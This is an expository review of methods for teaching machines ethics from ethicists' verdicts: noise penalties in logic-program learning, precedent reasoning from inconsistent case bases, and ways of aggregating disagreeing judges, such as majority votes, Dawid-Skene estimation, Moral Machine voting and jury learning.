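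With many weaving cases, the learner will probably still adopt the majority's principle, because fewer than half of the verdicts will come from the minority. It then treats the minority's consistent moral view as a collection of mistakes. With only three weaving cases, the minority will supply at least two of the verdicts about 22 percent of the time, and could then determine what the car does for everyone. Either way, the result depends on how many ethicists held each view and which of them judged the cases.

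A designer who records who gave each verdict can check whether the verdicts that the principle violates reflect a minority moral view. Random errors should be scattered across cases and judges, whereas a moral view produces violations that come from the same people and share some feature. The designer can then ask those people to judge the cases again to see whether the view is stable.

### Telling a mistake from a rare exception

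In a small case base, even a careful designer may be unable to distinguish a mistake from a real exception. Suppose that 5 percent of verdicts are random mistakes and that a general principle has real exceptions in 5 percent of case types. An ethicist gives a verdict that conflicts with the principle, and nobody else has judged a case of that type. The probability that she has found a real exception is

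(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 50 percent

A penalty forces the program to choose one of the two explanations, although the evidence is evenly balanced. If a second ethicist independently agrees with the first, the probability rises to 95 percent. Getting a second opinion is therefore much more useful than adjusting the penalty.

If the penalty is too high, the program *overfits*, fitting the mistakes in its examples as well as the real pattern. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) describes the typical result in inductive logic programming as an overly long program with extra clauses that each cover a noisy example. GenEth's driving principle comes close to this description, with five alternatives for six cases, but that does not show that any of the verdicts is wrong. Philosophers have a similar worry about moral theories that are adjusted to fit every intuition.

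If the penalty is too low, the program ignores real exceptions and may learn nothing. MedEthEx's principle for challenging a refusal, written as two rules with two conditions each, has six literals. An empty principle, with which the program would never challenge a refusal, violates only two of the four training verdicts. MaxSynth's cost function scores the full principle 6 and the empty one 2, so the learner would choose the empty one. Hocquette and Cropper also found in their experiments that minimizing description length works poorly with few positive examples, because there is too little data for a rule to summarize.

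A larger case base helps only if it contains several verdicts on each type of case. Suppose that a project collects 1,000 verdicts, that 10 percent of them are independent mistakes, and that exceptions and penalties count as much as in the driving example. If the verdicts cover 500 types of case with two verdicts each, both will be wrong in about five types (500 × 0.1²), so the program will learn about five false exceptions. If they cover 200 types with five verdicts each, a false exception requires at least four mistakes out of five, so the expected number is less than 0.1. The project avoids most false exceptions this way, but it covers fewer than half as many types of case.

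Some learners, instead of penalizing each error, stop when they find a hypothesis that violates no more than a chosen number of examples. This is faster, but Law and colleagues point out that it requires a good guess about the amount of noise. If the limit is too low, the learner may overfit or find no solution, and if it is too high, the learner may accept a poor principle when a better one exists.

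Whichever method a designer uses, the program can list the verdicts that its principle violates. People could then check whether each one is a typing error, a change of mind or a considered objection. Until they do, the penalty determines what the machine does.

### Whether machine ethics systems use these methods

Abeer Dyoub and Stefania Costantini of the University of L'Aquila have worked with colleagues on ethical agents that use answer set programming, the kind of logic programming that ILASP learns. Their systems would be well suited to trying penalties.

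Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe a customer service chatbot. A trainer enters requests and responses and labels each response ethical or unethical. In the first example, the chatbot advertises a product, without good evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the program learns a rule that every answer is unethical. The second example is an acceptable answer supported by evidence, so the program revises the rule to cover only unsupported answers. It keeps revising its rules to fit each new example. The paper doesn't describe any way to treat an example as noise, or what happens if the trainer gives opposite verdicts on the same facts.

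*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) uses a different learner for a robot in a home for elderly people. When a resident asks the robot to take insulin from someone else, it consults its "ethical teacher", Robin. It learns from six labeled observations that taking a person's insulin is unethical unless the robot knows that the person is not diabetic. Because Robin is the only judge, ethicists cannot disagree, and the robot would learn Robin's mistakes.

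*Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* names ILASP as a direction for future work because it is a new tool for learning answer set programs, not because it could handle disagreement. Both that paper and the chatbot paper say that ethicists could reach a consensus on the rules. The Andersons' policy instead requires agreement on individual cases. Ethicists could accept a rule even if some of them had disputed one of the verdicts it was learned from.

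None of these three papers appears to apply penalties or description length to real disagreement among ethicists, though other machine ethics systems may use them this way. The evidence that such learners tolerate noise therefore comes from problems involving graphs, journeys, cars and the like, where researchers either added the errors themselves or modeled one person at a time.

To test whether dissent is noise, a researcher could start with the five ethicists' answers in the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test. The researcher could train a learner on all the answers, list those that its principle contradicts, and give the same ethicists those dilemmas again, mixed with others. Treating dissent as noise would look reasonable if most of the dissenters changed their answers, but if they repeated them, the penalties would have been suppressing a real disagreement.

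## Reasoning from a case base that stays inconsistent

Courts often have to decide a new case when earlier decisions conflict, and they can't ask the earlier judges to revise their verdicts. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have formalized how a court could do this, and some of them have proposed a similar approach for machine ethics. The machine checks each new decision against every verdict in the case base, including contradictory ones, so the designer doesn't need to remove any to restore consistency.

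### The reason model of precedent

The method extends the *reason model*, a formal account of precedent in which each decided case ranks the reasons for one side above those for the other. Under this model, a court must decide consistently with how earlier courts weighed the reasons in relevant cases. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012) describe how to make such a model precise in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*.

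The philosophers Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty brought the model to machine ethics in *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022). *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), summarizes the project, which also involves Eric Pacuit. People build up a set of norms one decision at a time instead of writing down a complete set in advance. Different people can contribute, and each decision responds to particular circumstances. The researchers suggest applying this approach to a robot childminder.

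In the reason model, a case consists of *factors*, which are either present or absent. Each factor always favors the same side. A *reason* is a set of factors that all favor one side, and a judge who decides a case also states the reason for the decision. Suppose a judge decides a case with facts X and gives R as the reason. The decision then ranks a reason V for the winning side above a reason U for the losing side if

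U ⊆ X and R ⊆ V

The first condition means that every factor in U was present in the case, so the judge's reason had to outweigh U. The second means that V contains at least the factors the judge relied on. For example, if harm outweighs competence, harm and a false belief together also outweigh competence.

In this model, two verdicts contradict each other if they rank the same two reasons in opposite orders. The original model permits a decision only if the case base is consistent after the court adds the decision. Once the case base contains a contradiction, no further decision can make it consistent again, so the model permits no decision in any case, even one unrelated to the contradiction.

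### Adding no new contradictions

*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) develops a weaker rule that Horty had suggested. An inconsistent case base already ranks some pairs of reasons both ways. Under the weaker rule, a court may make any decision that doesn't add another such pair. If the case base is consistent, there are no such pairs and the rule is the same as the original one.

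Canavotto restates the rule in terms of two kinds of precedent. Suppose a system is considering a decision for one side and has chosen a reason for it.

- A *defeater* is a precedent for the other side that conflicts with the decision. The system's reason was present in that case but lost, and the reason that won there is also present in the new case.
- A *supporter* is a precedent for the same side that was at least as hard to decide that way. The system's reason includes everything the earlier judge relied on, and every opposing factor in the new case was present in the earlier one too.

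The rule bars any decision that has at least one defeater and no supporter. A decision without a defeater contradicts nothing. If a decision has a supporter, the case base already contains every ranking it would add, so it can't introduce a new inconsistency. A decision with a defeater but no supporter ranks the system's reason above all the opposing factors together. No precedent supports that ranking, and the defeater implies the opposite.

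### A patient who refuses treatment

Canavotto illustrates the rule with people who have moved abroad and want to change the country where they pay income tax. The example below keeps the structure of her case but moves it to medical ethics. As in MedEthEx, the system must either accept a patient's refusal of treatment or press him to reconsider. The factors in favor of pressing him are serious harm from going without treatment and a false belief about the treatment. The factors in favor of accepting his refusal are competence and a written directive setting out his wishes in advance.

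| Case | Factors for pressing | Factors for accepting | Verdict | Judge's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent A | Serious harm | Competence | Press | Serious harm |
| Precedent B | Serious harm | Competence, written directive | Accept | Competence |
| New patient | Serious harm, false belief | Competence | ? | ? |

Precedent A ranks serious harm above competence and Precedent B does the reverse, so the case base is inconsistent before the new patient arrives.

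Suppose the system evaluates accepting his refusal. Competence is the only factor in favor, so it has to be the reason. Precedent A is a defeater, because serious harm outweighed competence there and both are present again. Precedent B is not a supporter. Its judge accepted a refusal because of competence alone, but that patient had no false belief, so the judge never had to decide whether competence outweighs one. Acceptance therefore has a defeater and no supporter, and the rule bars it.

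Suppose the system considers pressing him because of the serious harm. Precedent B is a defeater, because competence outweighed serious harm there. Precedent A is a supporter, because its judge gave the same reason and the only factor against pressing, competence, was present there too. The rule permits this decision. It also permits pressing because of the false belief, which has no defeater. Every permitted decision is to press, so the system must press.

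Informally, the argument for pressing starts from the new patient's false belief, which makes his refusal harder to accept than the one in Precedent B and gives more reason to press him than there was in Precedent A. A judge has already pressed a patient when there was less reason to.

The contradiction matters more for other patients. In the following table, every patient is competent and faces serious harm.

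| Other factors | Accepting | Pressing | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written directive | Permitted | Barred | Accept |
| None | Permitted | Permitted | Either |
| False belief | Barred | Permitted | Press |
| Written directive and false belief | Permitted if the reason includes the directive | Permitted if the reason includes the false belief | Either |

The patient with no other factors has the same facts as the patient in Precedent A, yet the system may accept his refusal because the judge in Precedent B relied on competence alone and not on the directive. If the case base contained only Precedent A, the system would have to press this patient.

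For the patient with a false belief, by contrast, Precedent A alone determines what the system must do. The system would have to press him even if Precedent B did not exist, and if only B existed, it could press him or not. If A's judge was mistaken, the rule therefore extends the mistake to the new patient. B's judge might also think that a false belief makes no difference to a competent patient's right to refuse, but the system can't infer this from a case in which the patient had no false belief.

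### Why the system always has a permitted decision

Canavotto proves that the rule never bars both sides, however inconsistent the case base is. The proof is easiest to follow if each side's reason is all the factors in its favor. If the rule bars pressing, there must be a defeater, which is a precedent for accepting. That precedent had all the factors that favor pressing in the new case, and the reason that won there is present in the new case. These are exactly the conditions for the precedent to be a supporter of accepting, so the rule permits accepting. The same argument works in the other direction.

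It follows that obligations never conflict, so the system is never required both to press and to accept. Canavotto defines a decision for one side as obligatory if all the permitted decisions are for that side. Since at least one side always has a permitted decision, the system must press, must accept, or may do either.

The rule is also practical to compute. Applying the definition directly means checking every pair of opposing reasons, and 10 factors on each side give 2²⁰ pairs, or about a million. Looking for defeaters and supporters is much faster. If p precedents oppose the decision and q favor it, the system needs at most p + 2q comparisons of reasons, so 100 precedents split evenly need at most 150, however many factors there are. The work grows polynomially with the number of cases rather than exponentially with the number of factors.

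These guarantees concern the system's logic, not the quality of its decisions. Even if most of the ethicists' verdicts were wrong, the system would still have a permitted decision in every case and no conflicting obligations.

### Explaining an obligation

A doctor told to press a patient will want to know why, especially if she remembers the hospital accepting a similar refusal. Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh (2025), in *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents*, generate explanations as a dispute in which each side may answer the other only by taking more of the facts into account.

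In the medical version of the example, the side for pressing begins with serious harm alone. The other side adds that the patient is competent and relies on Precedent B. The first side then adds the false belief and relies on Precedent A. No facts remain to be added, so the dispute ends in favor of pressing. If the side for accepting begins with competence alone, its opponent adds serious harm and relies on Precedent A. The only remaining fact is the false belief, which doesn't help the case for accepting.

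The explanation therefore shows that the false belief resolves the conflict between the two precedents. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues prove that whenever the system has an obligation, this method produces an explanation for it and none for the opposite decision.

They have not yet developed explanations for cases in which the system may decide either way. In the example, these cases include the patient with serious harm and competence but no other factors. The doctor might most want an explanation there, because the system could have made the opposite decision on the same facts.

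### Choosing when either decision is permitted

A system that acts needs a way to choose between two permitted decisions. Canavotto suggests counting precedents when every available decision contradicts at least one. A decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In her example, the plaintiff should win because each possible decision for the plaintiff has one defeater and either one or two supporters, while the only possible decision for the defendant has two defeaters and one supporter.

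Counting supporters and defeaters doesn't help with the patient who has no other factors. Pressing him because of the harm has one supporter and one defeater, and so does accepting because of his competence. If another ethicist chose to press an identical patient because of the harm, pressing would have two supporters and accepting two defeaters, so the system would press.

Designers therefore need to control what enters the case base. Suppose the system breaks the original tie at random by accepting the refusal, then stores that decision as a precedent. Accepting now has two supporters and pressing has two defeaters. The system will accept every later refusal with the same facts, even though no ethicist has judged another case. A designer can prevent this by storing the system's decisions separately from the ethicists' verdicts.

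Canavotto leaves several questions open. Her rule does not determine which side should win when some decisions for each side are better than some for the other. It also isn't clear that a decision that contradicts no precedent is always better than one that contradicts a few but is supported by many.

### Ranking precedents by court and date

*When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) models a rule for resolving conflicts between precedents by following the most recent relevant decision of the highest court. Courts don't normally resolve these conflicts by counting the decisions on each side. Before applying the rule, a court sets aside decisions overruled by a court with the power to do so, and it may also set aside some decisions made *per incuriam*, or in ignorance of a binding precedent.

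One of their examples uses the courts of England and Wales. The High Court has a new case, and three earlier decisions are relevant. The Supreme Court decided one for the plaintiff but later overruled it. The Court of Appeal decided the other two, the earlier for the plaintiff and the later for the defendant. The earlier one was made per incuriam because it ignored a Supreme Court decision, but only the Court of Appeal or a higher court may disregard it for that reason. Both Court of Appeal decisions therefore bind the High Court, which follows the later one and decides for the defendant.

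Di Florio and colleagues prove that this procedure gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's remaining precedents were decided at the same time. They treat decisions from the same day or week as simultaneous, since neither court could have read the other's reasons. If two such decisions conflict, the procedure may not give a single answer.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) expresses the same ideas in a formal logic that could help check whether a machine learning program follows precedent. The paper describes this framework as theoretical. *Rule based Classifier Models* adds rules to the approach, which brings it closer to the reason model.

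### Whether ethics has a higher court

A hospital could create a similar hierarchy for its ethicists, letting its ethics committee overrule verdicts given on the wards and a regional committee overrule the hospital's. The system would then have a clear instruction whenever verdicts conflicted. But the UK Supreme Court changes what the law requires of lower courts when it overrules a precedent. A regional committee can change what the hospital's machine does, but it can't make it right to press a patient if that was wrong before.

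Dates have the same limitation. Di Florio and colleagues justify preferring recent decisions by noting that political, economic or social changes may affect how a court treats a precedent. Moral opinion changes too. Doctors once commonly concealed cancer diagnoses from patients, and a hospital would not want a machine to follow verdicts from that period. However, those verdicts are poor guides because people found good reasons to reject them, not because they are old. A new verdict could also be worse than the one it replaces.

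Dates are more useful for choosing between one ethicist's earlier and later verdicts, but they don't help rank the verdicts of five ethicists who all answered a questionnaire in the same week.

Per incuriam decisions may transfer to ethics better than the hierarchy of courts does. If an ethicist says she would have decided differently had she known about an earlier case or a medical fact, that is a good reason to give her verdict less weight, whatever her rank. But the formal model treats a court that goes against a binding precedent as ignorant of it. An ethicist who goes against an earlier verdict may know about it and disagree, so the designer would have to ask her.

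A deeper difference between law and ethics is that a court can have good reason to follow a precedent it thinks mistaken, because people have relied on it when making plans and contracts. An ethicist who thinks a colleague was wrong to press one patient has no similar reason to press the next. The best argument for following precedent in machine ethics is probably fairness, since a hospital's patients can reasonably object if the same robot treats two of them differently without a relevant difference between them. Fairness supports consistent treatment, but doesn't show which of two conflicting precedents the robot should follow.

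### Ranking precedents by how often others follow them

A designer could instead estimate each precedent's authority from the case base itself. Peters, Prakken and Bex proposed this in 2022 under the name *authoritativeness*. *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, by Morello and Ciabattoni, describes it as the share of the cases a precedent should govern that were decided the same way as the precedent. If a precedent applies to 10 other cases and 8 of them have the same outcome, its authoritativeness is 0.8.

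A simple share can be misleading when there are few cases. A precedent that applies to one case and matches it scores 1, while a precedent that matches 80 cases out of 100 scores only 0.8. Morello and Ciabattoni use Bayesian statistics to allow for this. If every level of reliability is equally likely at the start, the expected reliability is 0.67 (2/3) for the precedent with one match and 0.79 (81/102) for the one with 80.

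In ethics, this score measures how much other judges agreed with a verdict, not whether the verdict was right. An ethicist with a well-considered minority view would produce low-scoring precedents, and a penalty-based learner would similarly treat her verdicts as errors.

In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray tested several of these approaches on 201 US court opinions about whether police had enough evidence to keep detaining a driver they suspected of carrying drugs. The strictest method makes a prediction only if all the applicable precedents agree. The majority method follows most of them, and LOPA weighs them by their estimated reliability. They compared these methods with a random forest, a standard machine learning method, over 30 random divisions of the data. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to both outcomes.

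| Method | Cases decided | Score on decided cases | Score on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All precedents must agree | 69% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Majority of precedents | 83% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| LOPA | 86% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the last column, the researchers filled in undecided cases with the more common outcome, that the police had enough evidence. The methods then performed about equally well. Precedent-based methods can therefore compete with ordinary machine learning on an inconsistent case base while identifying the precedents behind each prediction.

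The result has limited relevance for machine ethics. The test measured how well the methods predicted what courts had decided, not whether the decisions were right. It also used none of the judges' reasons, so it did not test Canavotto's rule as she states it. Her own results are mathematical proofs, which don't show how a robot or hospital program would perform with ethicists' verdicts.

A system that can work with contradictory verdicts also gives its designer less incentive to look for distinctions that could resolve them, and the court opinions illustrate this risk. Courts sided with the police in some cases where the only factor was that the vehicle's contents suggested drugs, but sided with the driver in others where that factor was present along with additional evidence of drugs. When the researchers read the opinions, they found that the same factor covered both a strong smell of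 marijuana and weaker signs such as syringes. Recording the strength of the evidence would probably remove some of the contradictions.

### The judge's reason

Canavotto's rule requires each judge's reasons for a verdict, which many case bases don't record. GenEth, for example, stores the differences between two actions but not which of those differences the ethicist relied on. When reasons are missing, Morello and Ciabattoni use the simpler *result model*. It compares only the facts and outcomes of cases, which amounts to assuming that the judge relied on every factor in favor of the winning side.

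Under this assumption, Precedent B's reason in the medical example would be competence and the written directive together, rather than competence alone. Its ranking would no longer contradict Precedent A's, and the case base would be consistent, but only because the system had lost the judge's opinion that competence was enough. The system would now have to press the patient who is competent, faces serious harm and has no directive. With B's actual reason, it could have accepted his refusal.

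When collecting verdicts, designers can ask ethicists for their reasons, but the answers may be unreliable. The order of cases can affect philosophers' verdicts, and an ethicist might similarly give whatever reason the previous case brought to mind.

The model also gives more influence to judges who cite fewer factors. If B's judge cites only competence, her verdict can support accepting refusals from patients without a written directive, but it can't if she also cites the directive. An ethicist who wants her verdict to affect as many future patients as possible therefore has an incentive to cite a single factor, even if she relied on several. A designer could check for this by asking her to judge the same patient without the directive. If she would then press him instead of accepting his refusal, competence was not her whole reason.

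## Combining the verdicts of several ethicists

Designers can also ask several ethicists to judge the same case and combine their verdicts. Tolmeijer and colleagues give a reason to do this rather than keep machines away from disputed questions: keeping them away would lose the good they could do, such as preventing car accidents through autonomous driving.

Suppose five ethicists judge the driver who weaves in and out of his lane on an empty road, and three of them want the car to take control. A designer could record this result in three ways.

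| Design | What the system contains | What it shows about the dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | "Take control" | Nothing |
| Label with a strength | "Take control", with 60 percent support | How many ethicists dissented |
| One model per ethicist | Five models, three of which favor taking control | Who dissented, and who would probably dissent in a new case |

### Why two majorities cannot contradict each other

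Labeling each case with the majority verdict rules out opposite verdicts on the same case if there are no ties. Under some conditions, it also rules out contradictions between different cases. The machine ethics papers don't state this result or the one about cycles below, but both follow from applying standard voting theory to GenEth's definition of a principle.

Suppose every ethicist judges every case, they all use the same coding, and no ethicist contradicts herself. For any two cases, more than half of the ethicists gave the majority verdict in the first and more than half gave it in the second, so at least one ethicist gave both. Those two verdicts can't contradict each other, because she would then have contradicted herself. The majority verdicts therefore pass the pairwise test for contradictions, and a complete and consistent principle exists.

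The result can fail if even one ethicist is inconsistent. As the example of the two drifting drivers showed, no GenEth principle is consistent with taking control from the mild drifter and leaving the severe one alone. Suppose one ethicist would take control from both drivers, another would leave both alone, and a third would take control from only the mild drifter. Each of the third ethicist's verdicts wins by two votes to one, so the majority adopts the only one of the three positions that no principle fits.

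The guarantee can also fail if different ethicists judge different cases. One panel might vote to take control from the mild drifter while another votes to leave the severe drifter alone, even if every ethicist on both panels is consistent. A project that divides its cases among ethicists to save time therefore loses the guarantee.

### How majorities can form a cycle

Majorities can still conflict when there are three actions to choose from. Suppose the actions satisfy three duties to the following degrees.

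| Action | Duty 1 | Duty 2 | Duty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Three ethicists each rank the actions by a different duty. Duty 1 gives the order a, c, b; duty 2 gives b, a, c; and duty 3 gives c, b, a. By two votes to one, the majority prefers b to a, a to c, and c to b. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

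The positive cases for the three majority verdicts are (-2, 1, 1), (1, 1, -2) and (1, -2, 1). The sum of any two is positive on one duty, so they pass the pairwise test. All three fit the principle that an action is preferable if it does better on at least two of the three duties. None of the ethicists holds this principle, and each voted against one of the verdicts.

As in the earlier example of a cycle, every action is worse than one of the others, so no action is best. Suppose the machine compares two of the actions, keeps the preferable one and then compares it with the third. If it starts with a and b, it ends with c. If it starts with b and c, it ends with a. If it starts with a and c, it ends with b. The machine always chooses the action it considers last, so the order of the comparisons determines the result.

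A designer could prevent cycles of three actions by requiring each verdict to win more than two-thirds of the votes. Any three verdicts would then have at least one supporter in common, and an ethicist with a transitive ranking cannot support all three verdicts in a cycle. Preventing cycles of four actions requires more than three-quarters of the votes. With five ethicists, requiring four votes prevents both, but the case base would then have no verdict for any case that splits 3–2.

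### Voting on features as well as verdicts

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that the problem goes beyond rankings. They studied *judgment aggregation*, in which a group votes on several logically connected statements. They proved that a procedure cannot guarantee that the group's answers will be consistent with each other if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives the members equal influence, and decides every statement by the same rule, using only the votes on that statement.

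This matters for a case base because ethicists may have to vote on the features of a case as well as the verdict. Suppose three ethicists accept a simplified version of MedEthEx's principle: press a patient to reconsider only if his refusal is not fully autonomous and would lead to serious harm. They disagree about one patient.

| | Refusal not fully autonomous? | Serious harm? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
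| Ethicist 1 | Yes | Yes | Press |
| Ethicist 2 | Yes | No | Accept |
| Ethicist 3 | No | Yes | Accept |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Accept |

If the designer stores the majority's answer in every column, the resulting entry describes a patient who meets both conditions and whose refusal the professional should accept. It violates the principle that all three ethicists hold. The designer could avoid the conflict by taking votes only on the features and applying the principle, which leads the machine to press the patient, or by taking votes only on the verdict, which leads it to accept his refusal.

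Majority voting is safe if every contradiction is between two statements, as in GenEth, because any two majorities share at least one ethicist. Transitivity can make three verdicts contradictory even when any two of them are compatible, and three majorities may have no ethicist in common. The patient's case has the same structure, since any two of the majority's answers are compatible with the principle but all three together are not.

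### What a 3–2 split loses as a plain verdict

A case base of majority labels records a 3–2 split the same way as a unanimous verdict. For example, if a designer stored only the majority labels from the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, nobody could tell from the case base that the verdict in six of the dilemmas would reverse if one ethicist changed their mind.

The labels also don't record who dissented, so the designer can no longer check whether the dissent reflects a shared moral view or scattered mistakes. A learner that uses penalties would incur the same penalty for violating a 3–2 verdict as for violating a unanimous one, unless the designer set the penalties by hand.

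Storing the strength of each verdict would preserve some of this information. It would also supply the degree of certainty that Anderson and Anderson suggest attaching to each clause of a principle (each of its alternatives), based on the size of the majority behind it. They mention probabilistic versions of inductive logic programming only as a possible way to do this.

A designer who followed this suggestion would have to decide what the number means. A 3–2 split shows that 60 percent of the panel favors an action, but it can also serve as evidence that the action is right. Suppose each ethicist is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, and neither answer is more likely beforehand. Two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right with a probability of 80 percent, the same as a single ethicist. After a 5–0 vote, the probability is 99.9 percent.

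A clause also applies to cases that the ethicists never voted on. If they had split 3–2 on the weaving driver, the stay-in-lane clause that GenEth learned from his case would have a certainty of 60 percent wherever it applied, even in cases where staying in lane makes a collision more likely and perhaps none of the ethicists would accept the clause.

### Estimating which ethicists are reliable

Counting votes equally makes most sense if the ethicists are equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a way to estimate each judge's error rate when nobody knows the right answers. Its example was patient records, which can contain measurement errors.

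*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the full model. Each item has one true class, which is unobserved. Each judge has an *error matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true class. For the weaving driver, an ethicist's matrix would give the probabilities that she says "take control" when that is right and when it is wrong.

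The program starts by guessing the right answers, for example by using the majority's verdicts. It estimates each ethicist's error rates by comparing her answers with these guesses, then revises the guesses, giving more weight to ethicists who seem to make fewer mistakes. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Patterns of agreement make this possible. Suppose that the first of three ethicists agrees with each of the others in 58 percent of cases, and that the other two agree with each other in 52 percent. Let pᵢ be the probability that ethicist i is right, and let rᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1. If the ethicists make mistakes independently, and equally often whichever answer is right, then

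(share of cases in which i and j agree) − (share in which they disagree) = rᵢrⱼ

This gives r₁r₂ = r₁r₃ = 0.16 and r₂r₃ = 0.04. It follows that r₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so r₁ is 0.8 and the first ethicist is right 90 percent of the time. The other two are right 60 percent of the time. If the first ethicist wants the car to take control and the others want it to leave the driver alone, the odds in favor of taking control are

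(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4 to 1

The method therefore sides with the first ethicist, although she is outvoted.

The same agreement rates would arise if the ethicists were right only 10, 40 and 40 percent of the time. Ruling this out requires assuming that judges are usually right. Pullin and colleagues build a mild version of this assumption into their software, which by default starts from a 60 percent chance that a rating is correct.

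An error rate is the share of cases in which a judge departs from the true answer, so it has no meaning if there is no true answer. Pullin and colleagues acknowledge this when they say they want to estimate the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Their examples are anaesthetists rating patients' health and dentists assessing teeth.

Even if moral questions have true answers, ethicists may not make mistakes independently. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption is that annotators' responses are independent once the true label is fixed. Ethicists who share a moral theory will probably violate this assumption. Suppose a panel has two consequentialists who agree with each other in 90 percent of cases and a deontologist who agrees with each of them in 60 percent. The same formula then estimates that the consequentialists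 are right about 95 percent of the time and the deontologist only 61 percent. If the panel had two deontologists and one consequentialist with the same pattern of agreement, the deontologists would get the higher estimate.

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports a similar problem with people who labeled items as safe or unsafe. Dawid and Skene's method estimated that annotators recognized unsafe items 78 to 83 percent of the time but safe ones only 50 to 61 percent, which is close to chance. The paper attributes this result to legitimate disagreement, which the method counts as incompetence.

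### A vote among models of people

A program can learn what each person would choose and combine the predictions, instead of looking for a true answer. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18.3 million choices made by 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom an autonomous car with failed brakes should spare.

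Each possible outcome is a list of 23 features, x, such as the number of children and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each voter has a list of weights, β, one per feature. The voter's score for an outcome is β·x, the sum of each feature times its weight, plus some random noise. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference in scores into a probability. The program finds the weights that best explain each voter's choices and averages them over all voters. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and picks the highest. The researchers average the weights in advance because a car has no time to consult a million models.

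Averaging the ethicists' weights cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every action a single score. In the example with actions a, b and c, each ethicist puts all her weight on one duty, so the average weight on each duty is 1/3 and all three actions tie with a score of 1. However, each voter's model relies on fixed weights, which the Andersons rejected.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose two voters score outcome x 1 point above outcome z, and a third scores it 3 points below. The first two would each choose x about 84 percent of the time, and the third would almost never choose it. On average, x gets 56 percent of the votes, but the average difference in scores is −1/3, so the car chooses z. Because the noise is equally large for everyone, voters whose answers follow a clearer pattern get larger weights and more influence.

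Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average model chose the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options, and 95.1 percent with ten. This shows that averaging rarely changed the outcome, but not that the individual models were accurate. The typical visitor had made only 14 choices. In simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues, models based on 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84 percent of the time, and models based on 100 led to it 92 percent.

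They acknowledge that visitors may have been poorly informed or careless, and expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out. In a later project with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, the voters were a few dozen people involved in distributing donated food. Many made as many as 100 choices, and the models predicted their choices about 90 percent of the time. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on this approach, with possible uses such as setting priorities for kidney exchanges.

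### Jury learning

Averaging everyone's verdicts hides who disagrees. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) modeled each person separately and let the designer choose which people decide. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not toxic, annotators disagreed 36 percent of the time.

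The designer specifies the composition of a jury, for example six women and six men. The program repeatedly draws juries of 12 annotators who match this description and predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's result. It also shows how often juries of the same composition would decide differently, and can find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the outcome.

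Predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer per comment. A version given only the annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. A program given only an ethicist's school of thought might similarly miss much of what distinguishes her from her colleagues.

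Jury learning requires the designer to choose who gets a vote, but it doesn't settle who should. When Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries, the results differed from the standard model's on 14 percent of comments.

### Newer methods and small panels

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 works on learning from annotator disagreement in language processing and divides the models into three families. The first follows Dawid and Skene and estimates a hidden true label. The second trains a separate predictor for each annotator on top of a shared model. The third, which includes jury learning, represents each annotator as a list of numbers, so that one model can handle thousands of people who each labeled only a few items.

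Some newer methods fall between these approaches. Xu and Jurgens describe NUTMEG, a 2025 method that estimates annotators' competence but predicts a separate answer for each demographic group. It can therefore treat some disagreement as error without assuming that every group has the same right answer. A designer could try grouping ethicists by school of ethics in a similar way, although a panel of five would have only one or two members in each school.

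Other methods predict the disagreement. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) compares models of individual annotators with models trained directly to predict whether people will disagree about the values in an argument. A machine could use these predictions to recognize disputed cases, which GenEth's principles cannot do. Evaluation has changed too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes shared competitions that score how closely a predicted split matches the real one. A model that predicts 80–20 when the panel splits 60–40 gets some credit for the majority but loses points for understating the dissent.

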